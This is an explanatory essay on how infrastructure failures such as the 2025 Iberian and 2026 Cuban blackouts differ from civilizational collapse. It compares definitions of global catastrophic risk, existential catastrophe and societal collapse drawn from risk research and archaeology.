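# When an infrastructure failure becomes a civilizational collapse

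## Outage, disaster and collapse: the basic distinctions

Critical infrastructure means the systems a society needs to function, such as power, water, communications, transport, payments and food supply. These systems fail often. Usually a crew restores service within hours or days, leaving a repair bill and some lost business. Some failures do far more damage and kill people. Researchers who study global risks also discuss a worse case, in which an infrastructure failure brings down the civilization that depends on it. This has never happened in the modern world, so the discussion relies on smaller events and scenarios, and much of it depends on what people mean by "collapse".

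Two recent blackouts show how hard it is to tell at the start how long a failure will last. *Consequences of the Iberian Blackout Stretch across Europe*, from the Polish foreign-policy institute PISM, defines a blackout as a sudden and uncontrolled interruption of the electricity supply over a large area. One hit Spain and Portugal at 12:33 on 28 April 2025, and about sixty million people lost power. According to the timeline of NESO, the British grid operator, the final fall to zero voltage took twelve seconds. At the start of August 2026, Cuba's national grid failed for 36 hours. In the first hour, people in Madrid and Havana would have noticed much the same things, and they could not have known how long the blackout would last. Banco de España's *How do we pay when the power goes out?* describes the first hours in Spain as a time when people had little information but generally sensed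 that the situation was serious.

Most of Spain had power again by the next morning. The end of Cuba's August blackout is harder to date because the power shortage continued after the grid was reconnected. The state operator announced the reconnection on 4 August, but Cubans had by then had six islandwide blackouts that year on top of constant local cuts, according to an AFP report in the Jamaica Observer, *Cuba says electric grid reconnected after nationwide blackout* (2026). The whole grid failed again on 18 September. In late October, a line fault cut off Santiago de Cuba and Guantánamo while the island was short of more than 1,700 megawatts, according to The Rio Times report *Cuba Grid Fails Again in 2 Eastern Provinces* (2026).

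Nobody on the street could have seen the differences between the Spanish and Cuban blackouts in the first hour. Spanish operators could draw on working grids in France and Morocco while domestic power stations that can start without outside electricity came back up, according to the International Energy Agency's *Electricity 2026* (2026). Cuba has no neighbour's grid to draw on, and it was also short of fuel. CBS News, in *Cuba's power grid collapses again, leaving millions without electricity* (2026), counts the failures from January, when President Trump cut off fuel to the island.

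*What if America Went Completely Dark?* (Fitzgerald, 2026) introduces a New York Times Magazine article by Christopher Cox about the thousands of aging, hand-built transformers in the American grid. Transformers raise and lower voltage, and a grid cannot deliver power without them. If enough of them fail, the blackout could last years, which would be worse than the other two cases, though its first hour would look like theirs.

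But a society can survive even a blackout that never fully ends. When Cuba's grid failed in September, the energy ministry announced the outage on its X account and began its restoration procedures. A country that still has a ministry, a procedure and people to carry it out has kept much of its organization, however miserable the conditions.

### How one failure turns into several

PreventionWeb's *Critical Infrastructure Failure* adopts the United Nations definition of critical infrastructure, which covers the physical structures, facilities and networks whose services are essential to the social and economic functioning of a community. European Union law lists the sectors, including energy, transport, banking, health, drinking water, digital infrastructure and public administration. These sectors depend on each other, which matters more here than the small differences between such lists.

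The standard vocabulary for that dependence comes from Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly (2001), who distinguish four kinds in *Identifying, understanding, and analyzing critical infrastructure interdependencies*. A phone mast that needs electricity has a physical dependence on the grid. A card terminal that needs a message from a bank has a cyber dependence on the network carrying it. Geographic dependence comes from sharing a place, as in Germany's Ahr Valley in 2021, where one flood disrupted communications and made the roads impassable. Logical dependence covers links through rules, markets and human decisions. The Center for Infrastructure Protection & Homeland Security (2016) observes that most analyses concentrate on the other three.

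Infrastructure systems often depend on each other, which is called interdependence. *6G Resilience* (2025) gives the usual example: communications networks need power from the grid, and grid operators need communications to control it, so a single fault in either system can cause several in the other.

A cascade is a failure in one system that causes failures in others that depend on it. In the Spanish blackout, the failure spread from power to telecoms to payments to fuel deliveries.

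When the mains went off, backup power kept mobile data running for about two hours and calls for about four, according to Beck Peccoz (2025) in *Portugal and Spain blackout and its recovery*, a talk to network engineers. Card payments were affected next, because most of those made in Spanish shops need a live connection to the customer's bank, which checks the balance and the risk of fraud before approving the sale. The terminals had around 24 hours of battery life in average use, but without a connection they usually can't process a payment. Cremades, Esandi and Pérez (2025), in *The Impact of the 28 April 2025 Blackout on Spain's Payment Systems*, compared the day with a similar Monday three weeks earlier. Card spending from noon onward was about €340 million, down 55 percent from €757 million on the earlier Monday. At petrol stations it fell by 46 percent.

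Fuel supply failed next. Petrol stations were out of service, and with traffic lights out, the tanker lorries that should have refilled backup generators were stuck in traffic, so generators ran dry. Some of those generators powered communications equipment, so the fuel shortage added to the earlier failures in the chain. Staff at one small data centre in Madrid drained fuel from their own cars to run its only generator, and had twenty minutes' worth left when mains power returned. A public water company got its tanker through with a police escort.

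The actual chain of causes was more complicated. Petrol pumps need electricity, so the stations would have closed even if every card payment had gone through. Cremades and colleagues also attribute part of the fall in spending to human behaviour, since shopkeepers shut for the day and customers put off the purchases they could. This is a fair example of a logical dependence. The 55 percent therefore measures the drop in trade, not damage to the payment system, whose central parts kept running.

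Some services kept working through the cascade because they had a buffer or ran on computers the failure had not reached. A buffer is a stock that keeps a function going while its supply is cut. Large shops often had one in the form of generator fuel, and some could approve card payments offline, using the chip in the card. In the early afternoon, sales at large shops were close to normal, while sales at small shops fell by more than 80 percent at the worst moments. Spain's main interbank system was unaffected because its computers are in Italy and Germany.

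How far a cascade travels therefore has to be established case by case. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of ways AI might cause a civilizational disaster, takes the same approach to AI. It describes a local disruption involving AI as "not catastrophic by definition", because the consequences depend on what relies on the failed part, how quickly the effects spread, and which protections hold. The paper also discusses a well-known 2010 model by Buldyrev and colleagues, in which two coupled networks are more fragile together than either is alone. Applying that result to real infrastructure requires evidence about its actual dependencies and backups, and Spain had plenty of both.

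### The performance curve and four criteria

Engineers often picture a failure as a performance curve, a graph of how much of a service is working over time, from before the failure until after recovery. The line runs level, drops, stays low for a while and climbs again. Cremades and colleagues plot Spanish card payments minute by minute for the blackout Monday and a normal Monday on the same graph, where the gap between the two lines is the loss.

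The curve for a single event differs from one service to another. In many areas communications came back two hours after the power did. Cash withdrawals fell by 34 percent on the day and then ran at more than double their usual level for two days, as people made up for what they had missed and perhaps prepared for a second blackout. Estimates of how long it took to restore power also differ. The IEA puts it at 12 to 16 hours, Beck Peccoz at up to 18 and PISM at six to 24, presumably because they refer to different areas or different stages of the work. The Cuban curve would drop to zero, climb back to its earlier level, which was already too low, and drop again some weeks later.

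Four features of a failure might separate an outage from the collapse of a civilization. Breadth is how many places, sectors and essential functions fail at the same time. Duration is how long service stays below the level people need. Loss of restart capacity means losing the equipment, energy, information, skills or coordination needed to bring the systems back. Irreversibility means there is no realistic way to recover, even slowly.

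A curve of service over time shows duration, and curves for enough services and places also show breadth. Restart capacity does not show until someone attempts a repair, so two blackouts with very different futures can produce the same curve for an hour. Irreversibility is even harder to identify, because a curve that has stayed at zero for ten years could describe a society that will never recover or one that will start to recover in the eleventh.

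Official criteria mostly cover the first two features. Under EU law, the significance of a disruption depends on the number of users, the other sectors that rely on the service, the degree and duration of the impact, the area affected, and the operator's market share. The criteria don't include whether anyone would be able to carry out the repairs. That omission is reasonable when a regulator is deciding which companies must prepare for disruptions, but it would make the criteria a poor test for collapse.

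### Severe, collapsed, permanent

People who warn about infrastructure failure tend to conflate three claims. The first is that a failure is severe, meaning that it kills people, costs a great deal of money or deprives many people of something they need. The second is that it is a collapse, which here means a fast, large and lasting loss of the organization and capacities that make a society what it is. (Scholars of past societies have disagreed about the details of that definition, as discussed in a later section.) The third is that the loss is permanent, with no realistic way to recover.

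None of the three guarantees the next. Chile's blackout of February 2025 reached about 98 percent of the population and cost an estimated $450 million, but the system was back to normal by nine the next morning. The Texas grid failure of 2021 was less complete but lasted several days in a severe winter storm, and at least 246 people died. After Hurricane Melissa struck Jamaica in October 2025, some customers waited more than three weeks for power. All of these were severe, in rather different ways, but none led to the collapse of Chile, Texas or Jamaica. A loss can also be permanent without causing a collapse, as when a town loses its only railway line for good while the country around it carries on. And a society could in principle collapse and later recover, so showing that it has collapsed does not show that the collapse is permanent.

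An outage is easy to confuse with a civilizational collapse because "collapse" is also used for power grids. NESO labels those twelve seconds in April 2025 a collapse to zero voltage. The UK government, in its response to *NESO's North Hyde report*, calls the same event a "system-wide collapse", and CBS News reported that Cuba's grid had collapsed "once again". These uses are correct, since collapse in a power system means a runaway loss of control. In Spain, each generator that disconnected took some of the grid's voltage control with it, so the voltage rose further and more generators disconnected. A grid can collapse in this sense several times in one year, but it is hard to see how a civilization could collapse that often.

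"Catastrophic" has a similar problem. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) rates a national power outage "catastrophic" and warns of a domino effect on water, communications and transport. That is the highest of five levels of harm, and loss of drinking water receives the same rating. The ratings are based on reasonable worst-case scenarios, which deliberately exclude highly unlikely extremes. The rating therefore describes severity and is not official support for a claim about the end of industrial society.

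*Hazards and vulnerability in modern societies* (Petermann, Bradke and colleagues, 2010) is the best test of the distinction because it predicts collapse, not only disaster. Published by the German parliament's technology assessment office, it examines a power outage lasting at least two weeks across several German states and concludes that it would be nearly impossible to prevent "a collapse of all of society". Emergency power on livestock farms usually runs out after 24 hours, and few food warehouses can keep theirs going for more than two days. The federal government's communication networks last two or three days. Shop shelves empty within days. By the end of the first week, medical care has broken down across much of the area, and a large number of people may be injured or dead. Even with all the help available from inside and outside the area, the authorities could only lessen the effects.

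The study is strong evidence that such an outage would be severe, but much weaker evidence that it would cause collapse. It is a scenario and not a record, but it covers the sectors one by one, and Spain's experience fits its opening hours fairly well: phones, petrol stations and cash machines failed much as Petermann and colleagues had expected, while the banks' central systems held. The findings concern the days of the outage itself. To show collapse in the sense used here, one would also need reasons to think that courts, firms, public offices and supply chains would stay broken after the power returned. The scenario also leaves most of Europe working. Ships divert to other harbours, food comes in from other regions, and hospitals depend on other places being able to send medical supplies and staff. Petermann and colleagues offer no evidence that the damage would be permanent, and they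 don't claim it would be. The study's closing phrase, "a national catastrophe", seems about right.

The distinction matters because the same word can describe a costly week of disruption or the end of industrial society, and the two require very different evidence. Anyone who claims that an infrastructure failure would end industrial society has to show that it would spread well beyond one country, that it would outlast the buffers, and that repairs would fail. More examples of severe blackouts don't establish these points.

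The same caution applies to the claim that grids always recover. They have recovered repeatedly, but in a world that was mostly working, with fuel to buy, spare parts to order and often a neighbour's grid to connect to. Spain's quick recovery, helped by its connections to France and Morocco, is weak evidence about a failure that takes down those grids as well.

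## How global catastrophic risk is defined: deaths, damage and setbacks

Researchers who study worldwide disasters call their subject global catastrophic risk. It includes nuclear war, pandemics, asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes, climate change and artificial intelligence. Its definitions are an obvious place to look for a line between a very bad outage and the end of a civilization, but they differ widely. Some are based on deaths or financial losses. Others depend on whether civilization has suffered a setback, whether a shock was more than it could absorb, or whether humanity has lost its long-term future.

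The Black Death killed a large share of humanity in the fourteenth century, but most of the kingdoms, cities and churches of medieval Europe survived it. Covid-19 killed well over ten million people, by estimates of excess deaths (deaths above the number expected in normal years), and disrupted life almost everywhere. In a hypothetical third case, payment and communications systems fail around the world at a cost of $12 trillion, but few people die and engineers repair everything within a few months. Civilization survives all three events, so a definition of global catastrophe that includes them can't serve as a test for collapse, though it can be useful for other purposes.

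### Counting deaths and dollars

In their edited collection *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008) use "global catastrophic risk" loosely to mean a risk that might do "serious damage to human well-being on a global scale". A disaster that kills 10,000 people or costs $10 billion, such as a major earthquake, does not qualify. One that kills 10 million people or costs $10 trillion does, even if some region of the world escapes unharmed. They see no need yet for a precise cut-off between these levels.

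So 10 million deaths is a clear case, not a minimum. A disaster that killed two million people might or might not count. Baum (2009), reviewing the book, misread the definition as roughly 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage "or more", which makes those figures a minimum. *Towards an Integrated Assessment of Global Catastrophic Risk* (Baum and Barrett, 2018) is closer to the original because it puts the minimum somewhere between the high and low figures, but its dollar amounts are ten times too low.

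By this standard, global catastrophes have happened many times. Bostrom and Cirkovic list the Black Death, the 1918 flu, both world wars, the An Shi Rebellion of 756 to 763 and the famine of the Great Leap Forward, though the last two took place largely within China. Their definition therefore includes events that didn't end civilization. They classify risks by scope (how many people are affected), intensity (how badly) and probability. Their global catastrophes include harms of "endurable" intensity, which are significant but don't completely destroy people's quality of life.

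*Global Catastrophic Risks 2016* (Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and colleagues, 2016) instead sets the threshold as a share of humanity, at about a tenth of the world's population or a comparable impact. In a population of eight billion, that is 800 million deaths, eighty times the 10 million that Bostrom and Cirkovic treat as a clear case. Farquhar, writing in HuffPost, estimated that the 1918 flu killed as many as one in twenty people and the Black Death nearer to one in six. By the one-tenth threshold, the flu would no longer count as a global catastrophe, but the Black Death still would.

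The Global Challenges Foundation, which published that report, describes a looser version in *Components of Global Catastrophic Risks* that covers events that would "kill or seriously harm" more than 10 percent of humanity. Counting serious harm makes a big difference for infrastructure, because a long blackout could seriously harm far more people than it killed.

A higher figure, 25 percent, dates from at least the 1990s. Baum and Barrett cite Atkinson (1999) for it, while Baum (2024), in *Climate Change, Uncertainty, and Global Catastrophic Risk*, credits Morrison (1992), the report of a NASA workshop on detecting asteroids and comets. In *Climate Endgame*, Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) define a global catastrophe as both the loss of 25 percent of the world's population and severe disruption of critical systems such as food, within years or decades. They call a 10 percent loss with the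 same disruption "global decimation". They chose 10 percent because a loss of that size has happened before and 25 percent because one has not, which fits Farquhar's estimate for the Black Death.

| Definition | Black Death | Covid-19 | Repaired $12 trillion outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom and Cirkovic: 10 million deaths or $10 trillion is a clear case | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Cotton-Barratt and colleagues: a tenth of humanity | Counts | Too few deaths | Too few deaths |
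| Kemp and colleagues: a quarter of humanity and severe disruption of critical systems | Too few deaths | Too few deaths | Too few deaths |

The dollar figure works worst for infrastructure failures. It adds up lost sales, spoiled goods and repair bills, but doesn't show whether anything is still broken. In the hypothetical outage, repairs add to the total, so a society that can afford to rebuild may record a larger loss than one that cannot. Some of the lost sales may also only be delayed, like the shopping that Spaniards put off during the 2025 blackout. As the world economy grows, $10 trillion becomes a smaller share of it, so a less serious disaster can reach the threshold.

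Deaths are a better measure of harm, but they too are a poor measure of collapse, because a society can lose an enormous number of people and stay organized. Covid-19 killed more than 10 million people, while governments, power grids and food supplies kept working in most of the world. The Black Death is a harder case because it killed one in six people worldwide and, by common estimates, a third or more of Europeans. Even so, Europe kept most of its institutions.

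Death counts could also miss an actual collapse. Suppose power, payments and long-distance trade broke down across most of the world for thirty years, states fell apart, and 5 percent of people died. That death toll is too low to meet either percentage threshold, though the event could qualify as a comparable impact under Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' definition. It's fair to doubt that so few people would die, given the possible casualties described in the German parliamentary study of a much smaller blackout. If every worldwide breakdown killed a quarter of humanity, a death count would identify the right events, but it would still measure a consequence of collapse rather than the collapse itself.

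Kemp and colleagues define societal collapse separately. Their definition requires significant political fragmentation or state failure, together with a fairly fast, lasting and significant loss of capital and of the system's identity. Deaths appear only as a possible result of collapse.

### Why researchers use the numbers anyway

Baum and Barrett object that the thresholds are arbitrary and don't reflect any deeper reason for concern. Their opponents largely accept that the thresholds are arbitrary. Kemp and colleagues call their own percentages "partly arbitrary" and describe them as heuristics, not firm boundaries. Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues (2025), in *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk*, use 10 percent as a "non-prescriptive anchoring point". The Global Challenges Foundation doubts that a precise cut-off is possible or even meaningful.

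The case for the numbers is that people can measure them. Someone who wants to compare an asteroid strike with a pandemic needs a common unit, and deaths are about the only one that works for both. Modellers can estimate them in advance and demographers can check them afterwards, at least roughly. Bostrom and Cirkovic wanted to treat these risks as one field because attention is scarce and prevention costs money, so somebody has to decide which risks deserve more of each. For that job it hardly matters whether the line is at 8 percent or 12. (Legislators need countable thresholds too, as the AI laws discussed later show.)

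This is a good reason to use the numbers when choosing what to study, but it doesn't support inferring the end of civilization from a death toll or a repair bill. A forecast that an infrastructure failure would cost $10 trillion, or even $30 trillion, is only a claim about severity.

### Setbacks to civilization

The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, now part of the U.S. Code's title on *Domestic Security* (2022), defines global catastrophic risk as the risk of events "consequential enough to significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". It gives no figures for deaths or financial damage.

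The act also mentions infrastructure, but in another definition. It defines "global catastrophic and existential threats" as threats that may have consequences severe enough to cause "systemic failure or destruction of critical infrastructure or significant harm to human civilization". A threat can therefore qualify through infrastructure failure alone, and the phrase doesn't require that failure to reach beyond one country. The wording doesn't show that Congress regards a systemic infrastructure failure as a global catastrophe, because the definition of the risk still requires harm or a setback to civilization worldwide.

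The act does not say how large a setback must be or how long it must last. The Black Death would surely count as significant harm at a large scale. Covid-19 probably would too, since few people would call its harm insignificant. The repaired outage is arguable, because $12 trillion is a great deal of harm, but a civilization that has everything working again by the end of the year has not been set back very far. Since the act requires only harm or a setback, most cases depend on whether there is significant harm, which is the looser test.

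A lower category in the same part of the Code better reflects what makes an outage dangerous, including how long it lasts and whether outside help is needed. It covers disasters that cause extraordinary casualties or damage, or disruption that severely affects such things as infrastructure and government functions in an area. These may include incidents with a sustained national impact over a prolonged period, and incidents that quickly exceed the resources of state and local authorities. Congress included duration and the need for outside help in its definition for national disasters, but not in the one for global disasters.

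The act required the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency to coordinate an assessment, and they commissioned one from a research centre run by RAND, an American policy research organization. In *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) repeat the act's wording, but in their acknowledgements they describe the government's task as managing the threats of "global civilization collapse and human extinction". This suggests they think of a global catastrophe as something close to a collapse, which is much stricter than "significantly harm", but a phrase in the acknowledgements is weak evidence of how they would decide a borderline case.

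Their treatment of particular hazards is a little more informative. They report that a 2°C rise in temperature is considered catastrophic on a local to regional scale but not globally, so for them the geographic spread of the harm matters as well as its size. They also list AI's potential to destabilize critical infrastructure among its most significant consequences, along with effects on government and the economy. Destabilizing a system could mean anything from a short disruption to a permanent loss, and the statutory language doesn't specify which.

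Other setback definitions are just as wide. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization, has used the term for risks that could change humanity's very long-term trajectory for the worse. Its examples range from a sharp slowdown in the growth of living standards around the world to the end of industrial civilization and human extinction. The definition therefore covers both the end of industrial civilization, which people fear from a worldwide infrastructure failure, and a slowdown in which living standards could still be rising. Baum (2024) quotes a narrower wording from Avin and colleagues (2018), who speak of a significant reduction in humanity's ability "to survive in its current form", especially through the breakdown of critical systems. This wording at least refers to the systems people depend on, and it would exclude the outage once the repairs were done.

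### More than civilization can absorb

Baum and Handoh (2014), in *Integrating the planetary boundaries and global catastrophic risk paradigms*, sought a definition with a better justification than a round number. They define global catastrophic risk as "the risk of crossing a large and damaging human system threshold". Baum (2018), in *Resilience to Global Catastrophe*, explains this phrase in terms of resilience, a system's capacity to withstand disturbances while staying in the same general state. A global catastrophe is an event that exceeds the resilience of global civilization and may push humanity into a fundamentally different state, such as collapse.

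Arnscheidt and colleagues compare the state of a society to a ball in a valley. A shock pushes the ball up the side. If stabilizing feedbacks are stronger, the ball rolls back down, as when neighbouring regions send crews and power to a blacked-out country. If the shock carries the ball over the ridge, destabilizing feedbacks take over and each change causes more change in the same direction. Spain's generator fuel shortage, which added to the communications failures, was a small example of destabilizing feedback.

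On this view, the amount of damage matters only because it might push society into a different state. The $12 trillion outage was a large shock, but society returned to its previous general state, and the same seems true of Covid-19. The Black Death is less clear. Medieval society survived, but losing so many workers changed the relations between peasants and landlords in parts of Europe, which was arguably a different state. Whether it was depends on what "the same general state" includes. Arnscheidt and colleagues quote an older definition of resilience that requires a system to keep "essentially the same function, structure, identity, and feedbacks", which is more specific but still leaves room for argument over "essentially". The word "damaging" is also needed, because the Industrial Revolution moved humanity into a fundamentally different state too.

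Of these definitions, this one comes closest to collapse in the sense used here, because it depends on whether a society keeps its organization and not only on how much it has lost. But nobody knows where the threshold for collapse is. Baum points out that a collapse of modern global civilization has no direct precedent, so historical data can't directly give its probability or severity. Trade lets one region help another during a disaster, but supply chains that deliver goods just in time can also spread a failure around the world. It isn't obvious which effect would be stronger in a disaster larger than any so far.

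Baum and Handoh deal with the uncertainty by borrowing from research on planetary boundaries, which are limits on human damage to the Earth's environment. Researchers set each boundary at a safe distance from the point where they think a dangerous change might begin. Baum and Handoh add a similar boundary for human society. This is sensible for prevention, but crossing the boundary would show only that collapse had become more likely. The definition could also be circular. If collapse is the only sign that an event exceeded civilization's resilience, the definition can't help anyone judge a failure while it is still going on.

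The earlier paper *Adaptation to and recovery from global catastrophe* (Maher and Baum, 2013) applies resilience to a later stage. It considers whether people who have lived through a catastrophe, perhaps in small communities cut off from world trade, could withstand the conditions afterwards. The extreme failure at that stage is the death of the survivors. So civilization's resilience could fail while the survivors' resilience holds. A definition based only on whether a threshold has been crossed doesn't distinguish a society that later rebuilds from one that never does. Baum and Barrett make much the same criticism of Baum and Handoh's definition, which they otherwise prefer to definitions based on death counts.

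### Existential catastrophe

Bostrom's 2002 definition of existential risk, as Baum and Barrett report it, covers events that cause human extinction or permanently reduce humanity's potential. His 2013 version, quoted in the review *Extinction of the human species*, covers the premature extinction of intelligent life that originated on Earth and the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". The review counts an irrecoverable collapse as existential even if some people survive. The US act limits existential risk to human extinction. If civilization ended permanently and 100 million people lived on as farmers, that would be an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definitions but not under the act's.

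"Drastic" matters here as much as "permanent". Baum and Barrett suggest the term "permanent catastrophe" for any event that permanently lowers the total well-being of the people alive at each moment. They accept that even a single death could qualify if its effects never faded. This is consistent with their purpose of adding up value over the whole future, but the definition wouldn't work as a test for collapse because it sets no minimum size for the harm.

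Ord (2020) defines existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", where that potential is the set of all possible futures still open to us. Baum (2024) considers this definition unreasonably extreme because, read literally, it excludes any event that leaves even one good future possible, however improbable. His example is 20°C of global warming. Ord noted that people could still survive the heat in some coastal and high-altitude places, and found it hard to see how any realistic level of heat stress could cause an existential catastrophe. Baum replies that warming on that scale could plausibly bring down civilization, and that a few habitable coasts are a poor reason to exclude it.

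Baum is right about the literal reading, but people also use "destroyed" more loosely. They may call a house destroyed even if someone could conceivably rebuild it from the rubble. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, considers defining the catastrophe instead as a loss of expected value, which is the average value of all possible futures, weighted by their probability. If the chance of a good future fell from 80 percent to one in a million, almost all the expected value would be gone, although the good future would still be possible. This definition avoids Baum's problem, but it requires someone to supply the probabilities, and Greaves also asks what kind of probabilities they should be.

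The Black Death, Covid-19 and the repaired outage all fall far short of this standard, because each left humanity with a future much like the one it had before. But the standard would also exclude cases that a definition of collapse should include. If infrastructure failed worldwide and industrial society disappeared for two centuries before people rebuilt it, the loss would be temporary and might not be existential. (Whether a collapse could be permanent is a separate dispute.) A permanent worldwide tyranny, however, could meet the standard by destroying humanity's potential, even if every power station kept running.

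Defining existential risk also requires a judgment about what makes a future good. Kemp and colleagues find the usual definition too ambiguous for scientific work because it requires first specifying humanity's long-term values. Arnscheidt and colleagues avoid the term for a similar reason and instead use extinction risk and collapse risk, which they treat as kinds of global catastrophic risk. Extinction is easy enough to define, but for collapse they point to a separate literature that includes studies of actual societal collapses.

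## What scholars of past societies mean by collapse

Archaeologists and historians disagree about which past societies collapsed. Nearly all count the Western Roman Empire. Many also count the Classic Maya, whose cities in the lowlands of Guatemala and neighbouring areas emptied around the ninth century, but some Maya specialists deny that a collapse took place. Middleton (2013), in *That Old Devil Called Collapse*, quotes the archaeologist Arthur Demarest, who blames much of the controversy on terminology. People use "collapse" for different kinds of change and often don't specify whether a state, a population or a whole civilization collapsed.

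### Four definitions and what they measure

The most cited definition of collapse comes from *The Collapse of Complex Societies*, in which the anthropologist Tainter (1988) defines it as a "rapid, significant loss of an established level of sociopolitical complexity". Complexity here means how many different parts and roles a society has and how it organizes them into a working whole. A hunter-gatherer society has a few dozen distinct social roles, while modern European censuses list 10,000 to 20,000 occupations. When complexity falls, people specialize less, central control weakens, trade shrinks, less information flows between the capital and the provinces, and the state governs a smaller territory.

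Tainter also requires that the society had been at its level of complexity, or moving toward it, for more than one or two generations, which rules out the short-lived Carolingian Empire. The loss of complexity must take no more than a few decades, and he classes a slower or milder loss as decline.

Jared Diamond's popular book *Collapse* (2005) adds population, area and time. Its definition, quoted in Middleton's *Introducing Collapse* (2017), requires a drastic decrease in population, complexity, or both, over a considerable area and for an extended time. Middleton takes this to be mainly about depopulation, and Diamond's account of Norse Greenland, where starving people overwhelmed their chiefs and slaughtered the last cattle, fits that reading. But Diamond wrote "and/or", so either loss would be enough on its own. The Black Death could therefore qualify, since Europe's population stayed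 low for generations even though its states survived. Diamond concedes that any line between a collapse and a milder decline is arbitrary.

The archaeologist Colin Renfrew described collapse with a list of changes, which Cumming and Peterson (2017) summarize in *Unifying Research on Social–Ecological Resilience and Collapse*. A collapsing society loses, or nearly loses, its central administration, its elite and its centralized economy, while its people resettle elsewhere and its population falls. Excavators can check much of this. Tainter, who draws on Renfrew, describes survivors dividing up the great rooms of old palaces, taking stone from monuments, and moving upstairs as the lower floors decay. The list is harder to apply to modern countries, because the loss of a centralized economy can't be a sign of collapse in a country that never had one. It also doesn't specify how many of these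 changes a society must undergo to count as collapsed.

The economist Hanson (2007), in *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction*, defines social collapse as a fall in productivity out of proportion to the disruption that caused it. Hanson argues that a long failure of any one essential system, such as electricity or water, can destroy the rest. People may also stop cooperating. A judge who would normally refuse bribes might accept one when his life is at stake. Other people may then expect to get away with theft, and still others may stop investing in things that thieves could take.

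Hanson's evidence that harm grows faster than the shock comes from power laws. For many kinds of disaster, the chance that an event's severity *S* exceeds some level *s* is roughly *P*(*S* > *s*) = *ks*^−α, where *k* is a constant and a lower α means large events are relatively more common. For earthquakes, α is about 1 when researchers measure energy and 0.41 when they count deaths. Doubling the energy threshold therefore halves the number of earthquakes that exceed it, while the number falls by only about a quarter when the death threshold doubles. Hanson adds that social collapse may not be the reason for the difference. Another possible reason is that the death toll depends heavily on whether an earthquake strikes a crowded, badly built city.

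This definition has a gap as a test for the end of a civilization, because it sets a ratio of loss to damage but no minimum loss. A blown fuse that stops a factory for a week could meet the definition, while a war that destroys half of a country's factories and halves its output might not, because the loss is in proportion to the damage.

### Cumming and Peterson's criteria

Cumming and Peterson wanted a definition of collapse that would work for ecosystems as well as empires. They reviewed 17 cases, including the Western Roman Empire, honeybee colonies and the 2008 financial crisis, and proposed four conditions that a collapse must meet.

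To collapse, a system must lose its identity, meaning that its key actors, components and interactions disappear. Researchers have to decide beforehand which ones are key. Cumming and Peterson accept that this choice is subjective but argue that it is not arbitrary, because researchers can state their criteria and agree on them. They compare it to a child reaching adulthood, who becomes a different person in law but remains the same to friends and family. They also suggest using numerical thresholds where possible. For example, a forested landscape might lose its identity when forest covers less than 45 percent of it, because at that point a landscape losing trees at random starts to become more disconnected than connected.

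Cumming and Peterson note that a water system could collapse without social norms collapsing. If a country's grid broke up permanently into village generators, the country would lose its grid but might still have its courts, schools and elections.

The loss must also be fast compared with the time the system takes to renew itself. For human societies, Cumming and Peterson set the limit at about 25 years, or one generation. A redwood population could take a century to die out and still meet the condition, because redwoods live so long.

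A collapse must also involve a substantial loss of capital, which includes people, wealth, infrastructure and natural resources. Cumming and Peterson list the losses in events that people have called collapses, rather than setting one minimum for every case. Detroit's population fell by 60 percent, from about 2 million in 1950 to about 700,000 in 2013. The Lowland Maya population in Guatemala fell by more than 90 percent between about 790 and 890. When the Akkadian Empire of Mesopotamia broke up around four thousand years ago, the number of settlements fell by 40 percent and the settled area by 70 percent.

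These figures are less exact than they look. Elsewhere in the same paper, Cumming and Peterson put the loss of Akkadian settled area at 77 percent and report that the Maya population fell from 3 million to 450,000, a loss of 85 percent. Even Detroit's rounded totals imply a loss of 65 percent. Tainter adds that it is unclear whether the Maya population fell at the same time as the political system, and that some of the missing people may have emigrated.

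The list also includes events that would fail the other conditions. Detroit's decline took far longer than 25 years, and the Maya decline took about a century. Detroit also arguably kept its identity, since it is still a city with a government and working utilities. Its former residents had moved away rather than died in a disaster. The smallest losses on the list come from the 2008 crisis, when imports and exports fell by more than 10 percent in over 90 percent of the countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies. That loss was broad and rapid, but it would be strange to say those countries had collapsed.

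The last condition is that the consequences persist for more than a generation or "much longer than the typical dynamics of the system". Cumming and Peterson mention that losing critical infrastructure such as irrigation can lengthen recovery, so a failure that starts as temporary might become persistent.

Most earlier definitions of collapse included complexity, but Cumming and Peterson leave it out of their four conditions because researchers often can't measure it. Those who try may measure only one dimension, such as the number of levels in a hierarchy, which would miss much of the organization in a society built around networks. Cumming and Peterson also point out that a political system can become simpler and still keep its identity.

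This is a reasonable decision, but it doesn't remove judgment from the definition. People using Tainter's approach can still disagree about how much complexity a society has lost, and people using Cumming and Peterson's can disagree about which features made it that society. The second disagreement is probably easier to argue out in public, because people can list what they think a country must keep to remain the same country, and others can object to particular items.

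### Rome, Byzantium and the end of Soviet fuel

The Western Roman Empire easily meets three of the conditions. It lost its emperor, army and administration, along with much of its wealth, and a generation later nothing had replaced it. It is harder to show that the collapse was rapid. *How Civilizations Fall* dates its start to the year 166 and puts its length at 310 years, with each crisis followed by a period of stability at a simpler level. The coinage shows how early the trouble began. The denarius was about 92 percent silver under Nero and 58 percent under Septimius Severus, who died more than two and a half centuries before the western empire ended. Even counted from the invasions of the early fifth century, the fall took about seventy years.

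A limit of 25 years seems too strict for an ancient empire, because it would make the most famous collapse in history only a decline. One could also apply the limit to single provinces, some of which may have fallen apart much faster than the whole empire. The problem matters less for modern infrastructure, because a failure of power or payments would do most of its damage well within 25 years.

Whether the Roman Empire collapsed in the fifth century depends on which half of it one means. The eastern half, which historians call Byzantium, still had an emperor in Constantinople in 1453. Cumming and Peterson complain that people who discuss Rome's collapse usually mean the western half without saying so.

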